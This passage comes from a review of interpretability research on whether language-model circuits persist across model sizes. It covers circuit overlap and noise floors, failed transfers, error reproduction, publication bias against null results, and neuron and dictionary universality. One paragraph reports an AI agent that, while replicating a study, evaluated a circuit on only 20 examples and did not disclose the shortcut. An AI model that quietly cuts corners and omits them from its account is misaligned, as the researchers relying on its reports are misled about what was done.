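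The researchers' explanation is that the model has several routes for the same information. Their search algorithm removes a connection if doing so barely changes the output. When either of two routes is enough, the algorithm keeps only one, and small differences in the sample can determine which.

Perhaps these tests would have missed a real difference. To check, the researchers trained ten tiny transformers on a task with two rules. A cue at the start of the prompt determined whether the model should copy a token from the prompt or recall a memorised pairing. In six of the ten, ablation confirmed that the two rules relied on different components. The circuits for the two rules overlapped by only 0.211, compared with the 0.141 expected from their sizes alone, and the connections specific to one rule didn't help with the other. The method can therefore detect a large difference, but it might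 miss a subtler one.

The copying circuits were not perfectly interchangeable. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits for rarer words scored 92% on common words, while circuits for common words scored only 72% on rarer words. The researchers attribute this difference to the larger size of the rare-word circuits. In a second task, subject-verb agreement, most models showed the opposite asymmetry.

All these comparisons are between circuits in the same model. Comparing circuits across models of different sizes is harder, because a researcher can't run a small model's connections inside a large one to see whether they still work.

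The study also measured how much one common evaluation choice inflates a circuit's measured accuracy. The strict version leaves only the circuit's own connections intact, while the loose version also keeps every other outgoing connection from the circuit's components. For the core connections common to all five conditions, switching from strict to loose raised accuracy by 22 percentage points in the smallest model and 85 in the largest. The researchers say that most circuit studies, including the one by Tigges and colleagues, use the loose version. If the inflation generally grows with model size, as it did here, the loose version would make circuits in large models look more complete than they are.

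### Variants of a task that fail to transfer

*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* suggests the opposite. Of its 136 pairs of task variants, 43 transferred in both directions, 86 in only one, and 7 in neither.

To decide that a transfer had failed, the researchers compared the borrowed circuit with the variant's own circuit on the same 200 prompts. The borrowed circuit's shortfall in faithfulness had to exceed a noise floor, which they estimated as follows:

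1. Draw two random resamples of the variant's test prompts.
2. Measure the faithfulness of the variant's own circuit on each, and take the difference.
3. Repeat 2,000 times, and use the value that 95% of the differences fall below.
4. For each pair of variants, take the higher of their two floors.

The floors ranged from 1.3 to 21.9 percentage points, with a median of 5.6. The researchers dropped one more pair because its floor, about 122 points, was too high for any result to count as a failure.

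Of the seven pairs that failed in both directions, three came from replacing names with labels such as "Person X" in the indirect-object task, one in each of the three models tested (GPT-2 Small, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B). In GPT-2 Small, the circuit for names had a faithfulness of 56% on labels, compared with 83% for the labels' own circuit. The circuit for labels had a faithfulness of 60% on names, compared with 73% for the names' own circuit. These shortfalls of 27 and 13 points are far above the noise floor of 4 points. Three more pairs differed in which item in a list the model had to recall, and the last compared two harder versions of the indirect-object task.

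The study gives a scale for judging overlap between circuits that each contain 5% of a model's connections:

| Circuits compared | Overlap |
|---|---|
| Two halves of the same variant's data | 0.58 |
| Pairs that failed in both directions | 0.30–0.48 |
| Two random sets of connections | 0.026 |

The last figure follows from the size of the circuits. If two random sets each contain a fraction q of the connections, their expected overlap is about q ÷ (2 − q), which is 0.026 when q is 5%.

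Even the pairs that failed to transfer have far more in common than chance would produce. Overlap also does not predict transfer well. The median overlap was 0.54 for pairs that transferred in both directions, 0.55 for those that transferred in one, and 0.45 for those that failed in both.

The noise floor is probably too low, because the researchers kept the circuit fixed and varied only the test prompts. Repeating the circuit search too, as *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* did, would have captured more of the noise. Some of the 86 one-way failures might then disappear, and so might the weakest two-way failure, in which one shortfall was 5.9 points against a floor of 5.3. The failures between names and labels in GPT-2 Small seem much less likely to disappear.

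A second experiment shows why a high functional score doesn't establish a match. The researchers mixed examples of addition with examples of recalling which object is in which box, and searched Llama-3.1-8B for a single circuit covering both tasks. Its faithfulness was 92% on addition and 70% on recall. But the circuit for addition alone scored −17% on recall, worse than disrupting everything, and the circuit for recall alone scored 12% on addition. Most of the mixed circuit's connections came from one or both of the single-task circuits. So a circuit can pass the usual test while combining two mechanisms, only one of which might persist in a larger model.

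### Reading the two studies together

Raw overlap is similar in the two studies, at 0.366 for interchangeable circuits in Pythia-1.4B and 0.30 to 0.48 for pairs that failed to transfer. It is more informative to place each figure between what chance would produce and what a repeat search produces:

rescaled overlap = (observed − random) ÷ (repeat − random).

- Rare and common words in Pythia-1.4B: (0.366 − 0.014) ÷ (0.385 − 0.014) = 0.95.
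- Names and labels in GPT-2 Small: (0.30 − 0.026) ÷ (0.58 − 0.026) = 0.49.

The copying circuits are almost as similar as repeat searches allow, and the name and label circuits are about half as similar. This agrees with the functional tests, though the second figure is rough because the study gives a single reference value, 0.58, and the right one for GPT-2 Small on this task may differ. Some ambiguity also remains after rescaling, since the failing pair with the highest overlap still scores 0.82.

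The two results are compatible. Changing a word's frequency does not change the copying rule, but replacing names with labels changes the form of the text, and the model may well handle the new form differently.

### Circuits that reproduce successes but not errors

Most functional tests score a circuit on whether it gives the right answer. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) examined whether circuits also reproduce the model's wrong answers. On the indirect-object task, GPT-2 Small chose the wrong name in 884 of 100,000 sentences. They tested the circuit that Wang and colleagues had mapped by hand and circuits from three automated methods. When they replaced everything outside each circuit with average activity, the circuits matched 97.3–99.5% of the model's correct answers but only 11.4–41.7% of its errors.

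The hand-mapped circuit had a faithfulness of 96% but reproduced 15% of the model's errors. Both figures are possible because the errors are rare. A rule that always gave the right name would agree with the model on 99.1% of sentences and reproduce none of its errors.

Zhang and colleagues recovered some of the missing errors by searching for attention heads that the hand-mapped circuit had left out and adding 63 combinations of head and position. On 26,000 new sentences, the share of errors that the circuit reproduced rose from 14% to 75%, while its agreement with correct answers fell by only 0.4 percentage points. With random additions of a similar kind, the circuit reproduced 17–41% of the errors.

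Some of the added heads carried information about the object being given. When the researchers supplied these heads with information about a snack instead, the circuit went back to producing the right name in 107 of the 137 errors it had newly reproduced. This fits the earlier finding that GPT-2 Small usually fails when the object is "the keys". The original circuit describes how the model finds the recipient, but leaves out one way the object can interfere.

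Circuits do not always reproduce a model's correct answers more often than its errors. On a Python documentation-completion task, one automatically discovered circuit reproduced 69% of errors and 66% of correct answers. Some errors are also near-ties that any small disturbance could reverse. On a set of science questions, a circuit with 2% of Llama-3.1-8B's connections matched 80% of its correct answers and 55% of its errors, but only 47% of the correct answers that were as close as the errors. On the indirect-object task, however, errors were still reproduced less often than equally close correct answers.

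Zhang and colleagues didn't compare models of different sizes, but their result weakens any claim that two mechanisms match based on success alone. If two models each choose the right name 99% of the time, they must agree on at least 98% of sentences, whatever their mechanisms. Comparing their errors would be more informative. If the object causes errors in the small model but not in the large one, the two may share the familiar circuit but differ in what interferes with it. Shared errors would suggest a shared mechanism but not prove it, because models trained on the same text could learn the same bad associations and process them differently. A large model may also make too few errors to compare.

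### When a strict criterion creates a difference

Strict criteria can be just as misleading. Suppose a researcher requires an overlap of at least 0.5 before calling two copying circuits the same. The average overlap between repeat searches of the same model meets this threshold for Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M, but not for the three larger models. The mechanism would therefore appear to become unstable above 160 million parameters, even though the instability comes from the search.

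The number of possible connections seems to matter more here than the number of parameters. Pythia-1B has fewer possible connections than Pythia-410M, and its repeat searches agree slightly better. Since large models usually have more connections, using a fixed threshold will tend to show more discontinuity as models grow. Loosening the threshold until repeat searches pass avoids this, but may make it too loose to detect a real change.

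The two kinds of error probably affect different parts of the literature. Reports that a mechanism persists are more likely to overstate continuity, because they usually rely on loose criteria, either a head's behaviour or a circuit's performance. Reports that circuits differ often lack a noise floor, and Xu's comparison of single training runs is one example.

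## Failed transfers that are not published

Researchers who look for a small model's mechanism in a larger model and don't find it may not write up the result. If they are less likely to write up failures than successes, the literature will overstate how often mechanisms persist in larger models, even when every published comparison is sound.

### Why a failed search is hard to publish

A null transfer may mean that the mechanism is absent, the method is weak, or the code has a mistake, and a reviewer usually can't tell which.

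Karl, Kemeter and colleagues (2024) argue in *Position* that machine learning should publish more negative results. They consider the objection that a method may have failed only because of poor tuning or faulty code, and reply that successes can also come from lucky settings or hand-picked datasets, so reviewers should demand careful experiments either way. That seems fair for papers that propose a new method, but less so for reports that a mechanism failed to transfer. Misaligning tokens or reading the wrong layer can easily hide a mechanism, but will seldom produce a set of heads that beats a random control.

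*The Story is Not the Science* (2026), which tests automated checks of interpretability research, describes an AI agent replicating a study of how a model predicts several tokens in a row. The agent evaluated the circuit on only the first 20 examples and did not report that choice. When a second agent used the full dataset, the circuit performed better. A similar shortcut in a transfer study could make a mechanism that persists look as if it doesn't.

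How much a null transfer tells us depends on how often the method finds mechanisms that are there. Suppose that 60% of mechanisms persist, and that the method finds 70% of those and never reports one that is absent. After a failed search, the chance that the mechanism is present anyway is

(0.6 × 0.3) ÷ (0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4) = 31%.

If the method finds 95% of the mechanisms that persist, the chance falls to 7%. A researcher can therefore make a null transfer more convincing by showing that the method works on a similar model known to have the mechanism. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* includes a check of this kind, the comparison with each variant's own circuit. For a large model, researchers often have no known case to test the method on.

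### How the filter changes the published rate

Let p be the true persistence rate, a the chance that researchers publish a success, and b the chance that they publish a failure. Then

published rate = pa ÷ (pa + (1 − p)b).

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 50 of 100 attempted transfers succeed, and that researchers publish 90% of the successes and 20% of the failures. They would then publish 45 successes and 10 failures, so about 82% of the published attempts would be successes.

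Only the ratio of a to b matters. If researchers published 9% of successes and 2% of failures, the literature would be a tenth of the size and the published rate would still be 82%. Writing q for the published rate and r for the ratio a/b, we can turn the formula round:

p = q ÷ (q + r(1 − q)).

| Ratio of a to b | True rate if the published rate is 80% | If it is 90% | If it is 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
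| 0.5 (failures easier to publish) | 89% | 95% | 97% |
| 1 (no filter) | 80% | 90% | 95% |
| 2 | 67% | 82% | 90% |
| 3 | 57% | 75% | 86% |
| 4.5 | 47% | 67% | 81% |
| 10 | 29% | 47% | 66% |

Across these ratios, a published rate of 90% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 47% to 95%.

If the literature contains no failures, the formula gives a true persistence rate of 100% whatever the ratio, but this is misleading when there are few studies. Suppose researchers have published 20 successes and no failures. If the published success rate were 86%, this would happen about 5% of the time, so we can't confidently rule out that rate. With a ratio of 4.5, a published rate of 86% would correspond to a true persistence rate of 58%.

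The formula treats each attempt as either published or unpublished. In interpretability, one paper often covers several models, so researchers may report a null transfer as one row in a table or leave that row out. Covering several models in one paper probably gets some failures published, because a null result that couldn't support its own paper can appear beside a success.

### No direct measurement in interpretability

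No study seems to have measured how many failed transfers interpretability researchers leave unpublished. A count would require a list of all attempted transfers, including abandoned ones, and nobody keeps such a list. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *Reproducibility*, write that AI researchers seldom publish negative results. They give plausible reasons, including rejection by reviewers, the time it takes to write up a failure, and the few citations it attracts, but no counts.

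Any figure for how many failed transfers go unpublished currently has to come from another field, but a survey of interpretability researchers could provide a rough estimate. It could ask how many transfers they had tried, and how many of the successes and failures they had written up. Bell and Kampman (2021), in *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis*, describe a survey of more than 2,000 psychologists in which 67% admitted to selective reporting and 54% to devising a hypothesis after seeing the results. They say that someone could easily run a similar survey in machine learning.

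### Tracked experiments in social science

For *Publication Bias in the Social Sciences*, Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits (2014) started with a complete list of experiments from the archive of TESS, an American programme that runs survey experiments for researchers who win a competition for places. They followed up 221 experiments from 2002 to 2012, searching for papers and emailing the researchers when they couldn't find one.

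Franco and colleagues classified each experiment's results as strong, mixed or null, according to whether the researchers reported that the data supported their hypotheses. They did not reanalyse the data, partly because they thought publication depends on how researchers see their own results. In their slides, they report that two people classifying the same paper agreed about 90% of the time.

| Result | Share of experiments | Share published |
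|---|---|---|
| Strong | 41% | about 60% |
| Mixed | 37% | about 50% |
| Null | 22% | about 20% |

The ratio of a to b is therefore about 3. Excluding mixed results, strong results made up 65% of the experiments, but at these publication rates they would make up 85% of the published ones.

Most of the loss happened before any editor or reviewer saw a paper. Researchers never wrote up 65% of their null results, and among the experiments they did write up, Franco and colleagues found no significant relationship between the result and publication. Franco and colleagues also received detailed replies from 26 researchers who had not written up a null result. Fifteen had abandoned the project because they thought a null result couldn't be published, and nine had moved on to other work. The other two eventually published papers supporting their original hypotheses, using smaller and less representative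 samples. An interpretability researcher could do something similar by trying more model families until one showed the mechanism.

Two differences suggest a higher ratio in interpretability. TESS required samples large enough to make a null result informative, whereas a failed circuit search may just reflect a weak method. TESS researchers also had to compete for a place, and Franco and colleagues argue that people are more likely to abandon studies that took less effort to set up; scoring a model's heads against a template takes very little effort. But the ratio could also be lower, because a null transfer can be reported in a paper about something else, while a null TESS experiment largely had to be published on its own. A ratio of 3 is a reasonable starting point, but it could easily be wrong by a factor of two in either direction.

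### Registered reports in psychology

A second design compares ordinary papers with registered reports, which journals agree to publish before anyone knows the results. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel et al., 2021) examined the first hypothesis in each of 152 ordinary psychology papers and 71 registered reports. The results supported the hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports.

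If the two groups had tested equally plausible hypotheses, and the publication filter caused the whole difference, the ratio of a to b would be

(0.96 ÷ 0.04) ÷ (0.44 ÷ 0.56) ≈ 31.

This is far above the 3 from the tracked experiments, and it is probably much too high as an estimate of the filter alone. Scheel and colleagues suggest that registered reports may also contain fewer false positives, because researchers can't adjust the analysis until a result becomes significant. Researchers may also choose the format for riskier hypotheses.

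For interpretability, the comparison is mainly useful as a warning that a field can publish almost no failures even when many of its hypotheses fail. The size of the gap applies less well to interpretability, because psychologists usually judge a hypothesis by whether a result passes a fixed significance threshold, and much of the distortion comes from efforts to pass it. Interpretability researchers have no standard threshold for a match, but they can turn a failure into a success in other ways, such as loosening the criterion for calling two mechanisms the same.

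### Machine learning for fluid equations

The measurements of reporting bias closest to interpretability come from research that uses neural networks to solve the equations of fluid flow. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, read the abstracts of the 400 articles that cited one prominent paper in this field. Of the 232 abstracts that stated experimental results, 220 (94.8%) gave only positive results, 12 gave both positive and negative results, and none gave only negative results.

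This is high even compared with science as a whole. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) describes an analysis of more than 4,600 papers from many disciplines, in which the share with positive results peaked at 88.6% in 2005. But we can't infer the ratio of a to b from a high share of positive results, because the methods might simply have worked.

McGreivy and Hakim examined 82 articles that compared a neural network's speed with that of a conventional method. In 76 of them, the researchers claimed the network did better. McGreivy and Hakim judged that 60 of the 76 had used a weak comparison, such as a conventional method set to be far more accurate, and so slower, than it needed to be. They redid ten of the comparisons with a stronger conventional method, and the network lost in seven. Many of the published successes were therefore failures that had passed a lenient test, which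 is closer to the problem of loose criteria than to that of unpublished results.

In a natural experiment, they also compared the 76 articles that claimed an advantage with 60 articles on a type of network known to be slower than conventional methods. In the first group, 80% mentioned relative speed in the abstract, compared with only 8% in the second group. Only 12% of the second group mentioned it anywhere in the article.

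The contrast is weaker than it looks because an article had to compare speeds somewhere to be among the 76, but not to be among the 60. Among the articles that compared speeds at all, 80% of the first group (61 of 76) and 71% of the second (5 of 7) did so in the abstract, which is hardly a difference. We therefore can't derive a ratio of a to b from these figures. Still, 53 of the 60 articles omitted a comparison that would have gone against them, and their authors very probably knew it would, which suggests selective reporting. McGreivy and Hakim say that they have evidence of reporting bias but not proof.

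Interpretability shares conferences, preprint sites and career incentives with the fluid research, so it could plausibly have similar publication habits. But the fluid researchers were promoting methods they had built, so they had reason to be disappointed when a method was slow. Researchers who test whether a known mechanism recurs may care less about the result, unless their paper's main claim is that it does.

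### A transfer that partly failed

Some null transfers do reach print. Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer*, tried to predict a large model's circuit from a small model's, and reported that this worked for some pairs of models and hardly at all for others. Their method has four steps:

1. Score each attention head and MLP in the small model by its importance to a task.
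2. Multiply these scores by a matrix W, which has one adjustable weight for every pairing of a small-model component with a large-model component. This gives a predicted score for each component of the large model.
3. Convert each predicted score into a number m between 0 and 1, and set that component's activity to m × (activity on the normal prompt) + (1 − m) × (activity on a corrupted prompt).
4. Adjust W until the large model's output is close to normal, with a penalty on the average m so that W can't simply keep everything.

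Shao and colleagues then kept the highest-scoring components and measured faithfulness at a range of circuit sizes. The final score is the area under this curve. It can exceed 1 because a circuit that leaves out components favouring the wrong answer may do better than the full model. They compared the transferred circuit with one from an untrained W and one from a direct search of the large model. The next table gives their best result for each pair on multiple-choice questions. The last column is recalculated from their rounded figures.

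| Models | Untrained W | Transferred | Direct search | Recovery reported | Recovery above untrained W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, 1B to 3B | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 103% | 105% |
| Llama-3, 1B to 8B | 0.25 | 0.51 | 1.02 | 50% | 34% |
| Llama-3, 3B to 8B | 0.25 | 0.46 | 1.02 | 45% | 27% |
| Qwen-2.5, 0.5B to 1.5B | 0.25 | 0.30 | 1.07 | 28% | 6% |
| Qwen-2.5, 0.5B to 3B | 0.25 | 0.37 | 1.13 | 33% | 14% |
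| Qwen-2.5, 1.5B to 3B | 0.28 | 0.33 | 1.13 | 29% | 6% |

The reported recovery is the transferred score divided by the direct score, so even an untrained matrix would recover 22–25% in Qwen-2.5. With that baseline subtracted, recovery in the Qwen transfers is close to zero.

These six pairs give little support to Shao and colleagues' conclusion that transfer weakens as the gap in size grows. In Llama-3, going from 3 to 8 billion parameters is proportionally a slightly smaller step than going from 1 to 3 billion, yet recovery was less than half as good. In Qwen-2.5, recovery was best across the widest gap. The transferred circuits in Llama-3 also scored about the same for all three pairs. Recovery fell because the direct search did much better in the 8-billion-parameter model than in the 3-billion one, which raised the standard for comparison.

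It is also unclear whether the weak results are evidence about mechanisms. Shao and colleagues suggest that larger models may spread their computation over more components, or that the importance scores for Qwen-2.5 may be noisy, but their data can't distinguish between these explanations. There is some reason to think the method is at fault. When W is trained and tested on the same task, some choice of weights would reproduce the directly found circuit, whatever the small model's scores were. But training and testing on the same task gave only 0.30 for the first Qwen pair, against 1.07 for the direct search. The training missed a good circuit that W could represent, so the low score is not evidence that the mechanism was missing.

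For the same reason, success on the training task is weak evidence of a shared mechanism. Training W on the other tasks and applying it to a new one is a more informative test. In transfers from the 1-billion-parameter to the 3-billion-parameter Llama model, this test gave an average of 0.44 over six tasks, compared with 0.25 for an untrained matrix, which is some evidence that the two models' circuits correspond.

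Shao and colleagues also tried to transfer the indirect-object circuit from GPT-2 Small to GPT-2 Medium and GPT-2 Large, and they report this failure, the starkest, in an appendix. Direct search scored 1.42 and 1.30 in those models, while the transferred circuits scored between 0.22 and 0.30, about the same as an untrained matrix. The abstract and the description of the experiments mention only Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5, so someone collecting null transfers from abstracts would miss this published result.

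### Other published failures

*Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) reports a failure to transfer internal activity between models with different architectures. The models had half a billion to 7 billion parameters, and the researchers tested whether the transferred activity had the expected effect. Both attempts to transfer activity into Mistral gave null results, and the researchers say they have not conclusively identified the cause. They ran only 30 trials per pair of models. Even if all 30 had failed, a true success rate of nearly 10% would still be compatible with the data. The one success, from Qwen2 to Phi-3, only just passed the usual significance threshold.

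Xu's negative findings have also been published, and *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* reports failed transfers between task variants. These results compare architectures or task variants, so none of them cleanly tests the effect of model size. A failed transfer between two sizes of one model family would be much more informative about whether a mechanism persists across scale, provided the study also checked that its method would have found the mechanism if it were there.

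### Whether a change of mechanism is easier to publish

Publication bias could also favor failed transfers. If most researchers expect mechanisms to persist across scales, a failure is more newsworthy than another confirmation. Karl and colleagues observe that failures of established methods are easier to publish than failures of new ones, and that surprise makes a negative result more valuable. By that reasoning, finding a large model without induction heads would be very publishable. Venkatesh prominently featured his "phase transition", so researchers evidently don't always see discontinuity as something to hide.

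Researchers also have places to publish failures. Karl and colleagues list two workshops for negative results, one of them at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and a journal that has seen little recent activity. Preprint sites don't reject papers for having null results, and a forum post can be written in an afternoon. If these outlets made failures twice as likely to be published as successes, a published persistence rate of 80% would correspond to a true rate of 89%.

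This argument is strongest when the researcher finds a different mechanism in the large model. That is a positive discovery, and it also answers the reviewer's worry that the search didn't work. A researcher who finds nothing has much less to report. Suppose, with invented figures, that 30% of failed transfers turn up a different mechanism and researchers publish 90% of these, but that they publish only 10% of the rest. The overall chance of publishing a failure is then

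b = 0.3 × 90% + 0.7 × 10% = 34%.

If researchers also publish 90% of successes, the ratio of a to b is 2.6, and a true persistence rate of 50% becomes a published rate of 73%. The published failures would be misleading too, since researchers would have found a new mechanism in 79% of them but in only 30% of all failures.

The share of failed transfers that get published probably also depends on how well known the mechanism is. A failure to find induction heads would attract attention, but few people would read about a failure to find a mechanism that appeared in only one paper. The literature may therefore be fairly reliable about the best-known mechanisms and much less reliable about obscure ones, which are presumably the majority.

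Most null results in the tracked social-science experiments were never written up. If interpretability is similar, preprints and forums help less than one might expect. A preprint avoids peer review, but someone still has to write it. Forum posts take less writing, so they may help more, but a short post is also less likely to include the controls that would make a null transfer convincing. A count of published nulls that excluded forums would still miss some.

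Successful transfers are probably easier to publish than failed ones, although the difference could be small for well-known mechanisms. This judgement is based on evidence from other fields and on the difficulty of interpreting a failed search.

### Why the usual statistical corrections don't work

In medicine and the social sciences, statisticians can sometimes detect missing studies from the pattern of published ones. A funnel plot shows each study's estimated effect against its precision. Estimates from small studies scatter more widely than those from large ones, so the points should form a symmetrical funnel. If researchers leave small studies with weak effects unpublished, one side of the funnel will be thin. Selection models estimate how the chance of publication depends on a result's statistical significance, then give more weight to the kinds of result that are under-represented.

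Both tools need many studies that measure a comparable effect, with a standard error for each. Reports of persistence mostly say whether a mechanism was present, and each uses its own criterion. *Not Every Input Needs Everything* (2026), a review of methods for making AI systems more efficient, faced the same difficulty. It notes that funnel plots don't apply to vote counting, which tallies how many studies found an improvement. It instead compared the share of positive results in preprints with the share in papers from named journals and conferences.

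Interpretability researchers could compare the share of successful transfers in preprints and conference papers, but this would detect only selection that happens after a paper is written. If researchers drop most failed transfers before writing them up, the two shares could be the same while both overstate how often mechanisms persist across scales.

A funnel plot would be unreliable even if the effects were comparable. It relies on researchers being reluctant to abandon precise studies because they take substantial resources. In interpretability, researchers can make an estimate more precise by running more prompts through the same model, which takes little effort and adds no information about other models. A study of 10,000 prompts in one large model would look very precise but would provide only one case for judging whether a mechanism persists across scales.

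Corrections are possible in machine learning when the data suit them. *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (2025) examines how design choices affect the performance of language models, and had about six effect estimates for each choice. A standard correction of this kind fits a line,

estimated effect = β₀ + β₁ × standard error,

and takes β₀ as the effect that a perfectly precise study would find. The corrected effects were small. Grouped-query attention, for example, was associated with an increase in accuracy of about 0.034. Six estimates are few for such a correction, and the researchers point out that it can't account for designs that nobody trained or reported. Null transfers that nobody wrote up present the same problem.

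The published rate alone isn't enough to determine both the true persistence rate and the ratio of a to b. A true rate of 82% with no filter produces the same published rate as a true rate of 50% with a ratio of 4.5. The best available option is to report the true rate for a range of assumed ratios, as in the table above, or to calculate how many missing failures would change the conclusion. If researchers had published 18 successes and 2 failures, 16 unpublished failures, such as one abandoned attempt at each of 16 research groups, would lower the persistence rate to 50%, assuming no unpublished successes.

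## Drawing a fair sample of mechanisms

A new study could avoid the problem of unpublished failures by choosing its mechanisms in advance and reporting the result for each one. To choose them fairly, researchers need a list to draw from, which statisticians call a sampling frame. Pollsters can use the electoral register, but no such list exists for a model's mechanisms.

Researchers could instead sample behaviours from ordinary text, list every component of one kind, or use the features in a learned dictionary, but each method leaves out some mechanisms.

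### Behaviours drawn from ordinary text

To avoid choosing tasks by hand, a researcher could pick random positions in a large collection of text, keep those where the model predicts the next token well, and search for the circuit behind each prediction. No study seems to have compared model sizes this way. The nearest precedent is *BehaviorBox* (2025), an automated method for finding the kinds of text that one language model predicts better than another. When it was used to compare Llama models with OLMo models, some differences appeared at both 7 and 13 billion parameters. But because the method looks only for differences, it would miss behaviours that both models perform equally well, which are the most likely to depend on a shared mechanism.

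A random sample of text would mostly capture common behaviours. If a mechanism matters at one position in 10,000, a sample of 1,000 positions has about a 10% chance of including such a position. Sampling single tokens could also miss mechanisms that show up only over a whole answer, such as planning. One prediction may also depend on several mechanisms, which researchers would still have to separate.

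### Counting every component

Components are the only complete sampling frame, because a researcher can list every attention head or neuron (an individual unit inside an MLP) in a model. Xu scored all the heads in several models for attention to the induction target, and counted those that beat 99% of the scores for random positions. These heads made up 18.1% of the total in Pythia-160M, 18.5% in Pythia-410M and 25.8% in Pythia-1B, but 4.7% in OLMo 1B. In the abstract, Xu describes the share of specialised heads as conserved across an eightfold range of sizes. In the body of the paper, Xu limits this claim to models of the same family and similar scale, which fits the numbers better.

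Later work on neurons builds on the count by Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*. They ran 100 million tokens of text through five copies of GPT-2 that differed only in random seed. For each neuron in one copy, they found the most strongly correlated neuron in each of the others. They then subtracted the correlation that random mixtures of neurons would give, and called a neuron universal if the remainder averaged more than 0.5. In GPT-2 Medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (1.3%) met this threshold, compared with 4.2% in GPT-2 Small and 1.3% in Pythia-160M.

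Gurnee and colleagues varied the seed because they assumed it was the smallest possible change, so the result would roughly bound what to expect from larger ones. They say there is no principled threshold for counting a neuron as universal. In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) found that the universal share of neurons in GPT-2 Small was 11.3% with a threshold of 0.4, 5.7% with 0.5 and 2.4% with 0.6.

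Neither study compared models of different sizes. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) did so in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, using language models with about 100 million to 30 billion parameters. They ran the same text through two models from different families and counted the pairs of neurons that were each other's closest match. The number of pairs grew as a power of the total number of neurons, with an exponent between 0.5 and 0.7. If the same power law held across the models' range of 40,000 to 2 million neurons, the number of pairs would grow 7- to 15-fold, while the matched share of neurons would fall to 14–31% of its starting value.

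Good controls show that having more candidates to search can't explain the growth in matches. When the researchers scrambled the text positions for one of the two models, only about 20 to 100 matches remained, and their number did not rise steadily with size. Untrained networks also gave few matches and no trend. Loosening the matching rule raised the counts but barely changed the exponents, so the trend is more trustworthy than any one count.

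Each comparison paired models of similar size, such as Pythia-160M with OPT-125M and Pythia-12B with OPT-13B, so the result is still not a persistence rate. It measures how much two small models or two large models have in common, but not how much of a small model persists in a large one. The same method could measure that by matching Pythia-160M directly with Pythia-12B.

Dravid and colleagues report that the shared neurons in larger Pythia models responded more to code and mathematics, and less to general prose, than those in smaller ones, although all the models were trained on the same data. A search that started from the small model's shared neurons would probably miss many of the specialised neurons in the larger models.

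The relationship with model size may depend on the measure. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) scored 162 image models on how universal their representations were and found almost no correlation between those scores and parameter count (0.08). With 162 models, the true correlation could plausibly be between about −0.08 and 0.23.

### Why a share of neurons is not a share of mechanisms

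Suppose a model has 1,000 neurons and 20 mechanisms. Ten mechanisms use one dedicated neuron each, and the other ten are mixed across the remaining 990. A second model has the same 20 mechanisms but mixes the last ten differently. Only 10 of the 1,000 neurons, or 1%, would match, even though the models share all their mechanisms.

Dravid and colleagues' own explanation of their result works in much the same way. They rank features by importance and assume that the importance of the feature at rank r is proportional to r^(−β), with β above 1. The network has a limited budget for giving features clean neurons of their own, proportional to its number of neurons N. It gets diminishing returns from making any one feature cleaner, so it spends most on the important ones. The number of features clean enough to match across models then grows as

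matches ∝ N^(1/β).

The measured exponents of 0.5 to 0.7 correspond to a β between about 1.4 and 2. The derivation assumes that two models of matched size have roughly the same features. The theory therefore predicts a falling share of matched neurons even when the models share nearly all their features, so the fall can't be evidence that they share less. The researchers warn against treating the matched neurons as all of the shared computation, since circuits, attention heads and combinations of neurons can also carry it.

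Counting neurons also doesn't measure how much they affect a model's output. Nandan and colleagues disabled GPT-2 Small's universal neurons, about 5% of the total, and the model's predictions changed substantially. They report that disabling all the other neurons changed very little, which would be remarkable because those are about 95% of the model's MLP neurons. They call the other neurons a control group in their methods section, so they may have disabled only a sample. The result needs replication before anyone relies on it.

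### Learned dictionaries

Single neurons often have several unrelated roles, so researchers train sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that rewrite a layer's activity as a sum of a few entries from a long list of directions, called a dictionary. Ideally, each entry is one feature. A dictionary seems closer to a list of mechanisms than a list of neurons does, though a feature is an input or output of a mechanism, not the mechanism itself.

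Unfortunately, a dictionary's entries, or features, depend on how the researcher trains it. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of dictionaries on the same model and text, changing only the random seed, and found that well under half of the features recurred. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, varied the number of entries a dictionary may use at once, and counted a feature as stable if it had a close match in each of two other runs. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) varied the size of the dictionary, from 512 to 131,072 entries, in two models that turn texts into vectors, and counted features that had a match in every larger dictionary.

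| Study | Model | What changed | Features found again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M | Seed | 42% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | Seed | 30% |
| Lim and colleagues, 64 entries at once | Pythia-70M | Seed | 64% |
| Lim and colleagues, 128 at once | Pythia-70M | Seed | 56% |
| Lim and colleagues, 256 at once | Pythia-70M | Seed | 3% |
| *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* | Gemini embedding model | Dictionary size | 60% |
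| *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* | Nemotron embedding model | Dictionary size | 66% |

In each row, the model stayed the same and only the dictionary changed, so none of the rows compares models of different sizes. Even so, the share of features found again ranged from 3% to 66%. The lower figure for Llama doesn't show that larger models have less stable features, because its dictionary was also larger, and Paulo and Belrose found that larger dictionaries agree less.

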